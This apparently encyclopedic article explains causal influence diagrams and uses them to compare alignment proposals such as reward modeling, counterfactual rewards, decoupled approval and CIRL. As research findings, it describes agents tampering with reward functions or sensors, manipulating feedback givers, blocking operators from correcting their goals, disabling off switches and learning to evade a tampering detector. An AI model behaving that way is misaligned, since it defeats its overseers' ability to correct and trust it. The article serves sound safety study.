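# Comparing AI alignment proposals with causal influence diagrams

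## What a causal influence diagram shows and how incentives are read from it

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent (a person, company or computer program) decides, what it knows at the time, what it is trying to maximize, and which things in its surroundings cause which others. AI safety researchers draw CIDs mainly for alignment proposals, which are plans for building or training an AI system to do what people want. Such a system usually receives a score for its work, and researchers worry that it could raise the score in unintended ways, such as by altering how the score is produced or influencing the people who provide it. A CID helps show whether a design makes this possible.

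Causal influence diagrams draw on two older kinds of diagram. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well under uncertainty. Causal graphs, which owe most of their theory to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, use arrows for cause and effect, so a reader can work out what would happen if someone set one variable by hand. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), written at the AI company DeepMind, combined the two to find out what a system has reason to observe or influence. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) applies the format to agents built on language models, such as a coding assistant that must either run a script or refuse it.

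### The notation on one example

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes the example of a content recommender, an algorithm that picks posts to show a user and whose objective is clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests. They do not want it to show polarizing material that changes the user so that their clicks are easier to predict.

The diagram has five nodes. "Posts to show" is a decision node, usually drawn as a square, and the agent sets its value. "Clicks" is a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, and the agent tries to maximize its expected value (or the expected sum, if a diagram has several utility nodes). The other three are chance nodes, drawn as circles: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after the posts have influenced them. A chance node's value depends, perhaps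 with some randomness, on the nodes whose arrows point to it, and no agent in the diagram chooses it.

| Arrow | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions → model of original opinions | causal | the system's picture of the user depends on what the user thinks |
| Original opinions → influenced opinions | causal | later opinions grow out of earlier ones |
| Posts → influenced opinions | causal | reading posts can change a person's mind |
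| Posts → clicks | causal | some posts attract more clicks than others |
| Influenced opinions → clicks | causal | what people think affects what they click on |
| Model of original opinions → posts | information link | the system knows its model when it picks the posts |

Unlike the others, the last arrow is an information link because it points into a decision node. Information links are usually dotted and show what the agent knows when it decides, which is all the decision can depend on. The recommender can therefore fit its posts to its model of the user but not to the user's actual opinions, which it never sees directly. Arrows may not form a loop, so the system cannot see the clicks before it chooses the posts.

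A graph like this gives only the structure. To calculate anything with it, one must also specify the possible values of each variable and, for every node except the decision, a rule for how its value depends on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Everitt, Ortega and colleagues call the graph together with these rules a model. The agent then chooses the rule for the decision, called its policy, and a policy is optimal if no other yields higher expected utility. Many models fit the same graph. An arrow only permits an effect, so the posts may change the user's opinions a lot in some models and slightly or not at all in others. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct effect in every model that fits the graph.

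### The incentive to control a variable

To tell whether the recommender has an incentive to change people's opinions, we have to separate the clicks that result from changed opinions from the rest. Even if opinions change and clicks go up, the posts might have attracted those clicks anyway. *Agent Incentives* separates the two with a counterfactual in which the user sees the posts that the system actually shows but has the opinions that some other choice of posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the system's influence on opinions matters to its success.

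*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2021 paper, reduces the choice to political or apolitical posts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that political posts stir up a user and earn ten clicks, while apolitical posts leave the user with calmer opinions and earn five. The optimal policy is to show political posts. If the user saw those political posts but held the calmer opinions, the posts would earn six clicks. The system therefore has what the 2021 paper calls an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because it can change its utility by influencing them.

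In general, take a decision *D*, a variable *X* and total utility *U*. Write *X*<sub>d</sub> for the value that *X* would have if the agent chose *d*, and pa<sub>D</sub> for what the agent observes before deciding. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision *d* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right].$$

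The right-hand side is ordinary expected utility, which is ten clicks in the example. The left-hand side is expected utility when only *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*, which is six clicks. The comparison concerns the same user under two different choices, so it needs a slightly richer model than a table of probabilities. In that model, all randomness comes from background variables, and every other variable except the decision is a fixed function of its parents and its own background variable.

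If political posts instead earn ten clicks whatever the user's opinions are, the incentive on opinions disappears, but the system still shows political posts, and they still stir people up. Carey explicitly excludes such side effects from the definition and defines a separate "impact incentive" to cover them. A finding of no instrumental control incentive therefore means that the system gains nothing through its influence on the variable, though it may still change the variable. The definition doesn't describe a motive either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats intention separately, in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, although the same graphical test works for both intention and instrumental control incentives.

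A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the decision through *X* to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks meets this condition. The user's original opinions do not meet it because, although they affect clicks, no directed path leads to them from the posts.

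Under an earlier definition, in the first DeepMind paper, an agent had an "intervention incentive" on any variable that it would profit from setting at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Requiring the path to begin at the decision rules out incentives on variables the agent cannot influence.

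### What a path proves

In the theorem, a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model that fits the graph produces it. The two halves of the proof show how strong a claim this is.

Suppose first that no path runs from the decision through *X* to utility. Then either the decision cannot change *X* or *X* cannot change utility, so replacing *X* with the value it would have had under another decision does not change utility. This is true for every setting of the background variables and every policy, so the two sides of the formula are equal and there is no incentive. The argument uses only the structure of the graph, so it holds for every model that fits the graph, however capable the agent is.

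For the other half, suppose there is such a path from the decision through *X* to the utility node. Carey's thesis constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If *X* instead took the value it would have had under the choice 0, the later variables on the path would also be 0, and so would the utility. An incentive therefore exists in this model, but the real system may be nothing like this artificial one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) says that a diagram can establish only the absence of such instrumental goals, "and never their presence."

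Carey leaves open how often a system has an incentive that its graph admits. He suggests that it might be possible to prove that the incentive is nearly always there, since a comparable result holds for statistical dependence in causal graphs. He also points out that the test doesn't measure the incentive's strength. A recommender that gains one click in a million by shifting opinions has the same diagram as one that depends on outrage for its clicks. The test is therefore most useful to someone who wants to argue that a design is safe in a particular respect and can remove the path, for example by rewarding the recommender for the clicks the user would have given if the posts had not changed their opinions. A path that remains is a reason to look more closely at the actual system.

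### The incentive to respond

The second notion, the response incentive, concerns what influences a decision. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the agent's decision. This can be desirable, as when a machine responds to an instruction to shut down, or undesirable, as when an admissions program responds to an applicant's race.

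To test for a response incentive, an analyst removes the information links from observations that cannot help the agent, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. An observation cannot help if it adds no information about the utility that the decision affects, given everything else the agent observes. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a diet program that observes a user's step count and an estimate of walking distance computed from that count. The estimate adds no useful information, so its link is removed. The recommender's link stays because its model of the user carries information about what the user will click on. This leaves a path from original opinions through the model to the posts, so the graph admits a response incentive on original opinions. The designers intended this response when they asked for posts that suit the user.

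### The 2019 comparison of alignment proposals

In June 2019, four DeepMind researchers, Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg, used causal influence diagrams to compare the leading alignment proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial agents that exceed human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, they observed that these proposals are hard to compare because they rest on different concepts and assumptions. For example, two of the best known both have a machine learn what a person prefers, and it takes some work to say how they differ.

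The paper compares "frameworks," which are ways of building or training an AI system, or of placing it in an environment, so that it learns or achieves some goal. A framework is more general than an algorithm. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out training methods and task details to describe the behavior to expect from increasingly intelligent agents under a given framework. They acknowledge that this choice limits the graphs, which treat a system as a rational agent that already knows the framework it faces, and so barely represent limited reasoning ability or inputs crafted to fool the system.

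The paper contains thirteen diagrams in two groups. Seven show systems that act over time. These build on the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In this model, an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Three diagrams show ordinary reinforcement learning, with the environment known, unknown or partly hidden. A fourth allows the agent's reward function to change while it operates, and in a fifth the agent uses its current reward function to judge predicted futures. The last two show proposals that learn from people. Reward modeling trains an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows.

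The other six diagrams show systems that answer questions:

- supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers
- a predictor whose answers can make themselves come true
- the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward in an imagined world where nobody reads the answer
- debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge
- iterated distillation and amplification, where a person combines a weaker system's answers to easy questions in order to train a stronger system on hard ones
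- comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's picture of many narrow services that feed one another

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues consider question-answering systems somewhat safer because they do not act on the world directly or plan far ahead. But their second example in this group shows that an answer can still affect the world once people read it.

### Several decisions, several agents

The theorem on instrumental control incentives covers graphs with one agent and one decision. Nine of the thirteen diagrams fall outside it, because the seven diagrams of systems that act over time contain more than one action, and those of debate and comprehensive AI services contain more than one agent. The comparison also predates the theorem and uses the first paper's intervention incentives, which is why it treats a system's "incentive and ability" to affect something as two separate things.

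When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at the others, so its policy for the others has to be fixed before asking about that one. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the lock then stays shut regardless. Carey proves that, for a single agent, the test can still rule out an incentive whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. If every other decision is treated as a chance node and no path runs from the remaining decision through the variable to utility, the agent has no incentive to control the variable at that decision. Under this treatment, information links into the other decisions count as ordinary arrows, so a path may run through the agent's own later actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add a rule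 for interpreting such paths. If every path from a variable to reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else.

The theory of incentives is less settled for several agents. In a multi-agent CID, each agent has its own decision and utility nodes, and the analyst typically looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) develops such models and draws CIRL as one of them. It describes the existing theory of incentives as confined to one agent and one decision, and calls the extension to several an important next step because many safety proposals involve more than one agent. Carey's thesis, a year later, still leaves the problem open and explains why it is hard. A second agent that knows the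 first one's policy may adapt to it, so the two policies can affect each other in ways the arrows don't show. This might create an incentive that the single-agent test would rule out. Conversely, an agent in equilibrium behaves in fewer ways than a chance node could, which may rule out incentives that the single-agent test allows. Researchers who read incentives off the diagrams for CIRL or debate are therefore arguing informally, and their argument needs some account of how the human or the rival system will respond.

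## Reinforcement learning and reward modeling

In their 2019 comparison, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues base all seven diagrams of agents that act over time on the diagram for a Markov decision process, in which a reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. That diagram has three nodes for each time step: a chance node for the state of the world, a decision node for the agent's action and a utility node for the reward. Arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from each state to the reward for that step. An information link runs from each state to the action at that step, so the agent can base its action on the current state. Links from earlier states would be harmless but unnecessary, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

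In this diagram, every path from an action to a reward passes through a state, so the agent can earn more reward only by changing the world, for example by moving a box to where the designer wants it.

Two further diagrams cover agents that know less. In an unknown Markov decision process, the agent doesn't know how the world responds to its actions or which states give reward. Two hidden chance nodes represent these unknowns, and information links let the agent learn about them from past states, actions and rewards. In a partially observed process, the agent sees only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. Because the agent is uncertain, it has a reason to collect information, since a reward it sees now can improve its later choices. But it has no reason to alter the reward function, because no arrow leads into that node. Leaving out the arrow amounts to assuming that the agent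 can't change how a state turns into reward.

### When the agent can change its reward function

That assumption can fail in practice, because some physical system, usually a nearby computer, calculates the reward. To allow for this, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the reward function a node of its own at each time step. Write $S_i$ for the state at step $i$ and $\Theta^R_i$ for the settings of the reward function at that step. The reward is then

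$$R_i = R(S_i;\Theta^R_i).$$

An action can now affect the next state, the next settings of the reward function, or both. This creates a second path to reward, action → reward function → reward, alongside the intended one, action → state → reward. An agent that uses the second path is tampering with its reward function, which researchers often call wireheading.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

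$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the settings start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each setting also has a tile on the grid and flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on that tile. The agent gets the most reward if it flips the rock setting to +1 and fills the goal area with both diamonds and rocks. Similar flaws exist in real software. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

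The path shows only that tampering might increase the agent's reward. Whether it does depends on the size of the rewards. In an invented example with five steps, the agent can work at each step for a reward of 1, or it can edit its reward function, which gives no reward at that step but makes every later step give 10. Working at all five steps gives a total of 5, while editing at the first step gives 40. An agent that adds up the rewards it will actually receive therefore prefers to edit. Even if it works for three steps and edits at the fourth, its total is 13.

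### Judging the future by the present reward function

In current-reward-function optimization, the agent uses a model of the world to predict the states each plan would lead to, then scores all of those states with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

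In the five-step example, editing the reward function at step one is now worth at most 4, compared with 5 for working throughout. The edit itself earns nothing, and under the present function each of the other four steps is worth 1 if the agent works and 0 if it doesn't.

For this to work, the agent must be able to calculate the reward of a state it has only imagined, so it needs access to the reward function itself. Many agents that plan with a model instead learn to predict future reward from the rewards they have seen, which is not a safe substitute. If such an agent steps on the tiles by accident a few times, a good forecast will include the higher reward that can follow, and the agent will start to plan for it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that planning with the reward function is easy to confuse with planning with a learned forecast.

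The method also leaves open what the agent should assume about its own later choices. If its reward function changes halfway through, it may spend the first half carrying rocks into the goal area and the second half carrying them out again. Such behavior is time-inconsistent, and there are two ways to plan for it:

- A TI-considering agent (TI is short for time inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. It plans backward from the last step, working out what it would do there under each possible reward function.
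- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will go on serving its present reward function, whatever happens to that function in the meantime.

Neither agent edits its own reward in the example above, but they differ when humans want to change it. Suppose the operators intend to replace the agent's goal after step one, and nothing the agent does for the new goal has value under the old one. The agent can spend step one blocking the replacement, which leaves four steps for work.

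| Agent | Score it predicts if it lets the operators act | Score it predicts if it blocks them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 1 | 4 | blocks |
| TI-ignoring | 5 | 4 | does not block |

The TI-considering agent foresees that it will abandon its present work once the operators replace the goal, so it expects one step of work if it cooperates and four if it doesn't. The TI-ignoring agent expects five steps of work if it leaves the operators alone, and it would lose a point by blocking them. Its forecast is wrong, since the operators do replace the goal and the agent then pursues the new one. The design depends on this error. The agent accepts the correction because it plans as though the correction will not affect what it does.

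Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw the TI-considering agent by treating each action as the decision of a separate agent, since each may serve a different reward function. The direct path from reward function to reward disappears, but a longer one remains. The first action affects the next reward function, which affects the next action and, through it, a later state that is rewarded by the first agent's standard. The first agent can therefore gain by keeping the reward function as it is. In the diagram for the TI-ignoring agent, no path leads from later reward functions to reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. That diagram shows the world the agent assumes when it plans, which differs from the world it acts in.

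A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents and hackers, but also from its owners. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't protect its reward function at all, so in the grid world it would walk across the reward tiles if they lay on the shortest route, flipping its own goal in the process. It might also destroy the channel its operators use to send corrections, just because the channel was in the way. Designers could change the reward function to penalize such damage, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can specify these penalties reliably for complex tasks.

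The analysis also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a trading partner could inspect the agent's code, the agent might gain by changing its own goal to make a promise credible. The diagram would then need an arrow from the reward function to the state.

Whether a trained agent resists interference also depends on its learning algorithm, so two agents with the same reward can differ in this respect. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarizes a study of agents whose users can interrupt them or override their actions. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, updates its estimates as if the agent will be free to make the best choice at the next step. It therefore ignores interruptions and doesn't try to disable its off switch. Evolutionary methods keep the variants that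 score best over whole episodes. Interruptions can affect that score, so these methods favor agents that disable the switch and conceal how they will behave. Experiments in small grid worlds matched both predictions.

Under current-reward-function optimization, an agent may still be able to falsify the information its reward function uses. Suppose the reward function judges the grid through a camera, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over the lens. The current reward function gives the picture a high score, so using that function to evaluate predicted futures doesn't prevent the tampering. The tampering path is action → camera → observation → reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recommend calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the state instead. An agent that remembers taping a picture to the lens doesn't conclude that a diamond is in the goal area, so it gets no extra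 reward. The designers then have to define the task in terms of the agent's internal beliefs, which may be harder to interpret than a camera image.

### Learning the reward from human feedback

Outside games, it is hard to write a good reward function by hand. In reward modeling, the agent learns one from people while it works. They may compare two of its attempts, demonstrate the task or give numerical ratings. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add the human's preferences, $\Theta^H$, and the feedback at each step, $D_i$, to the basic diagram. The agent never observes the preferences directly. The feedback and reward are

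$$D_i = G(S_1,A_1,\ldots,S_i,A_i;\Theta^H), \qquad R_i = M(S_i\mid D_1,\ldots,D_{i-1}).$$

Here $A_i$ is the agent's action at step $i$. *G* is the process by which people give feedback based on what the agent has done and their own preferences. *M* is the reward model, which a training program fits to all the feedback so far.

An action at step one affects the feedback at step one, which helps determine the reward at step two. The action also affects the next state, which affects later feedback and, through it, still later rewards. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback, by the test from the previous section. The agent can increase its reward by bringing about states to which the reward model assigns high reward, or by changing the rewards the model assigns.

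In another version of the grid world, the agent doesn't know whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. Each is worth +1 or −1 to the user, with equal probability. The agent can ask an expert, who reports the true values, or a fool, who is happy with anything and reports +1 for both. The reward model assigns each item its reported value. In a simplified example with one rock, one diamond and no walking time, an agent that asks the expert collects only the items the user wants, so it and the user each gain 1 on average. An agent that maximizes reward instead asks the fool, because it can then collect both items and earn 2, although the user gains 0 on average.

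A robot might show its user a sample of each material before asking which to collect, or it might first announce that people who choose rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife. Both conversations follow the same arrows, action → feedback → reward. The expert's answers are useful because they depend on what the user really wants, but this dependence is a detail of *G*, and the graph shows only which variables *G* takes as inputs. An analyst therefore can't tell from the graph whether the agent is informing a human or deceiving one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also cite a real case in which a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand where the human evaluator would think it had done so. A successful grasp would have earned approval along the same path.

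Removing the path would not solve the problem, because people could then no longer respond to what the agent does. An analyst can distinguish honest influence from manipulation only by adding detail to the diagram, such as a node for what the human believes.

Current-reward-function optimization also applies to a learned reward, but here the TI-considering version is less appealing. If the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their opinions, a TI-considering agent runs from both, because either might change its present reward function. Once one of them catches it, it avoids only the other, so if the fool catches it first, it keeps running from the expert. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid anyone, but it has no reason to look for the expert either and wanders until it meets one of them by chance. Its designers therefore have to make sure that good feedback is much easier to come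 across than bad.

### Freezing, updating and retraining

The diagram above assumes that the reward model keeps learning while the agent acts. Developers can also train the model first, then freeze it, or freeze it for one round at a time and train a new agent each round. These choices change which paths exist in the diagram.

| Arrangement | Does a path lead from the agent's actions through feedback to its own reward? | What can still go wrong |
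|---|---|---|
| Reward model frozen before the agent starts | no | the agent finds states that the model overrates |
| Reward model updated while the agent acts | yes | the agent influences the feedback |
| New agent trained each round on an updated model | no, if its reward ends with its round | one agent's accidental influence on people affects the next agent's reward |

When the reward model is frozen, people have given all their feedback before the agent acts, so the agent can't influence that feedback. But the agent may find states that the model wrongly rates highly, and nobody will correct the model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues classify this as a badly specified reward rather than tampering, because the agent doesn't interfere with the reward process. They therefore favor updating the model during training, so that people can respond to what the agent does. The files that hold a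 frozen model also need protection, because an agent that can edit them again has the path action → reward function → reward.

When developers train a new agent each round, they gather feedback on the current agent's behavior, update the reward model, and use it to train a successor. In a multi-agent diagram, feedback on the first agent's actions affects the successor's rewards but not the first agent's, so the first agent gains nothing by influencing the feedback.

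This argument requires the first agent's reward to stop at the end of its round. If the reward also counts states that the successor brings about, the diagram contains the path action → feedback → successor's actions → later states → first agent's reward, and the first agent has the same reason as the TI-considering agent to preserve its goal. The argument also assumes that the successor is a different agent. If developers instead keep training the same network, the analyst has to decide whether to draw one agent or several. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model agents that learn while they act. They expect many of their results to carry over to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

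In recursive reward modeling, people use agents from earlier rounds to help them evaluate a later one. Someone judging a long computer program could have one assistant look for security flaws and another test whether the program is fast enough. This is meant to let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, and better-informed users should also be harder to fool. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues include the assistants in *G*, the process that produces the feedback, so the diagram looks the same as for ordinary reward modeling. They considered drawing each assistant as an agent but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. An assistant inside *G* has no decision or utility node, so the simple diagram can't show whether it has its own incentive to mislead the user.

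### Counterfactual reward functions

Another repair leaves the agent free to influence its feedback but calculates its reward from feedback that it could not have influenced. The designers choose a safe policy, meaning a simple way of acting that they trust, such as walking to the user and staying there. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that evaluates each possible plan in four steps:

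1. It predicts the states and the feedback that the plan would produce.
2. From these and its past experience, it infers what the user wants.
3. It predicts the feedback that the user would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start.
4. It works out the reward function that this imagined feedback would have produced, and uses it to score the states from step 1.

The diagram is a twin network, a graph that represents the actual world and a counterfactual one, joined by shared background variables. The agent's rewards depend on the states in the actual world and the reward function in the counterfactual one. No arrows lead from its actions into the counterfactual world, so it can't raise its reward by corrupting feedback in the actual world.

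Suppose the safe policy stays in the part of the grid where the expert lives and never reaches the fool. An agent that knows what each would say can work out that the safe policy would have led to the expert's answers, so it uses those answers to score every plan. Asking the fool and collecting both items now earns 0 on average instead of 2, while collecting only what the user wants still earns 1.

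The only remaining paths from actual feedback to reward run through the agent's later actions. By the rule for interpreting such paths, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about what the user would have said. This is often desirable because it encourages the agent to learn, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that an agent could also learn more by forcefully interrogating its user.

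The agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Such corrections could be common, since users often correct an agent for doing something that a more cautious one would never have tried. The method also requires a policy that is known to be safe and a causal model accurate enough to predict what would have happened under that policy, and it can take a lot of computation.

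According to Everitt, Carey and colleagues, researchers first developed these repairs without formal causal analysis, but they all work by cutting causal links. Current-reward-function optimization cuts the link by using a reward function from before the action. It has to deal with time inconsistency and gives the agent no incentive to learn what the user wants. The alternative is to base reward on something the agent can neither change nor see, such as counterfactual feedback or, in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a fixed reward that only the human knows. This gives the agent an incentive to gather information, but it has to infer the hidden quantity, and a faulty inference method can lead it to the wrong goal.

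### Decoupled approval and its experiment

The repairs so far concern idealized planners. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a different repair on trained neural networks. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is given its long-term consequences. The agents therefore only need to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, which researchers call myopic optimization.

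Approval alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose an agent can either work or press a button. The supervisor rates work 1 and pressing the button 0, but the button adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. An ordinary algorithm learns from ratings of the action the agent has just taken. It receives 1 for work and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button.

At each step, decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and the algorithm learns only from the rating. If the agent presses the button half the time, the extra 10 points are as likely to be added to a rating of work as to a rating of pressing the button. Work then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so the ratings still reflect the supervisor's preference for work.

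The proof for policy gradients, a family of algorithms that directly adjust the probabilities of actions, follows the same reasoning. Let $k$ be the action that the supervisor rates, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval in state $s$, and $c$ the corruption caused by the action that the agent takes. The average adjustment to the policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

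The term $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the corruption has no effect on average. The proof requires $c$ to be independent of $k$, which is why the algorithm draws the two actions separately.

The experiment used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent that moves a block changes the feedback it receives. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. No humans took part, and the approval ratings came from a neural network trained with access to the true rewards. The researchers counted an episode as tampering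 if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
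| Comparison agent that receives the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental contact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matches that rate. However, most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came with myopic approval, before any decoupling. A myopic agent doesn't go out of its way to reach the blocks, but it tampers when it comes across them during the task. Uesato and colleagues warn that the benefit of myopia depends on the task. If a single action were a high-level instruction that set off a long series of movements, it could be enough to tamper.

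In tests on a separate agent, the tampering detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The Q-learning version of decoupled approval needs a statistical correction because it queries some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%, and Uesato and colleagues describe a case in which the uncorrected algorithm converges to tampering. The corrected and uncorrected versions receive the same feedback, so a causal influence diagram that shows only the feedback and the objective would look the same for both. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyze the learning algorithm and don't assume that it maximizes a known utility.

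Uesato and colleagues' guarantee holds only if tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular, such as an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is helpful. They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings and note that their simulated world may violate it. They also assume accurate approval, although a supervisor may find it harder to judge an action that the agent never carries out. The results are averages over only two training runs per agent. Each run took roughly 100 million steps for the approval agents, which is far more feedback than people could supply.

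*MONA* (2025) cites the decoupled approval paper and keeps the myopic half of the design. It combines myopic optimization with approval that looks further ahead, and presents this as a way to reduce multi-step reward hacking (gaining reward in unintended ways). Myopia has the same role in REALab, where it removes the incentive to seek out the blocks but leaves the incentive to move them once they are within reach.

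## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In reward modeling, a training program turns human feedback into a reward, so an agent can gain by influencing the feedback. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) has no computed reward. The agent's objective is instead to satisfy a person's actual preferences, which it never observes and has to infer from what the person does.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the idea as an improvement on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. The paper identified two flaws in aligning machines this way. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers from a coffee drinker will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, the method assumes that people act as if no robot were there,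 but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else how to make it.

### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. It starts with a random draw of the state of the world and of a preference parameter $\theta$, which then stays fixed. Only the human sees $\theta$, though both players know how likely each value is. At each step, both see the current state, choose an action and observe what the other did. The next state depends on the current state and both actions. Both players receive the same reward,

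$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta).$$

The robot does well only if the human does, but it can't calculate the reward because it doesn't know $\theta$. Its policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example, they make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers that she probably values staples much more than paperclips, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own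 items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

This plan works only if the robot knows how to interpret her choice. The best pair of policies depends on the two players being able to coordinate before the game starts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

### The diagram beside that of reward modeling

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw CIRL by taking the diagram for a Markov decision process and adding nodes for the human's action at each step, $A^H_i$, and the human's preferences, $\Theta^H$, which correspond to $\theta$ in the game. The human's actions and the machine's actions are both decision nodes, and the two players share the utility nodes.

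Arrows run from each state and both players' actions to the next state. Each reward has arrows from the current state and from $\Theta^H$. Information links run from the state to both players' actions, from $\Theta^H$ to the human's actions, and from the human's actions to the machine's later ones. No information link runs from $\Theta^H$ or from any reward to the machine's actions, so even at the end the machine may be unable to infer how high the rewards were.

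If we treat the human's actions as a kind of feedback, the diagram has much the same nodes as the one for reward modeling, but the arrows differ.

| Connection | Reward modeling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences → reward | only through feedback, which trains the reward model | direct |
| Preferences → what the human does | they shape the feedback | the human knows them when choosing each action |
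| What the human does → next state | no arrow | direct, because the human acts in the same world |
| What the human does → reward | feedback changes how later states are rewarded | only by changing the world or what the machine does |
| Reward → machine's decisions | the machine receives its rewards | the machine never sees its rewards |

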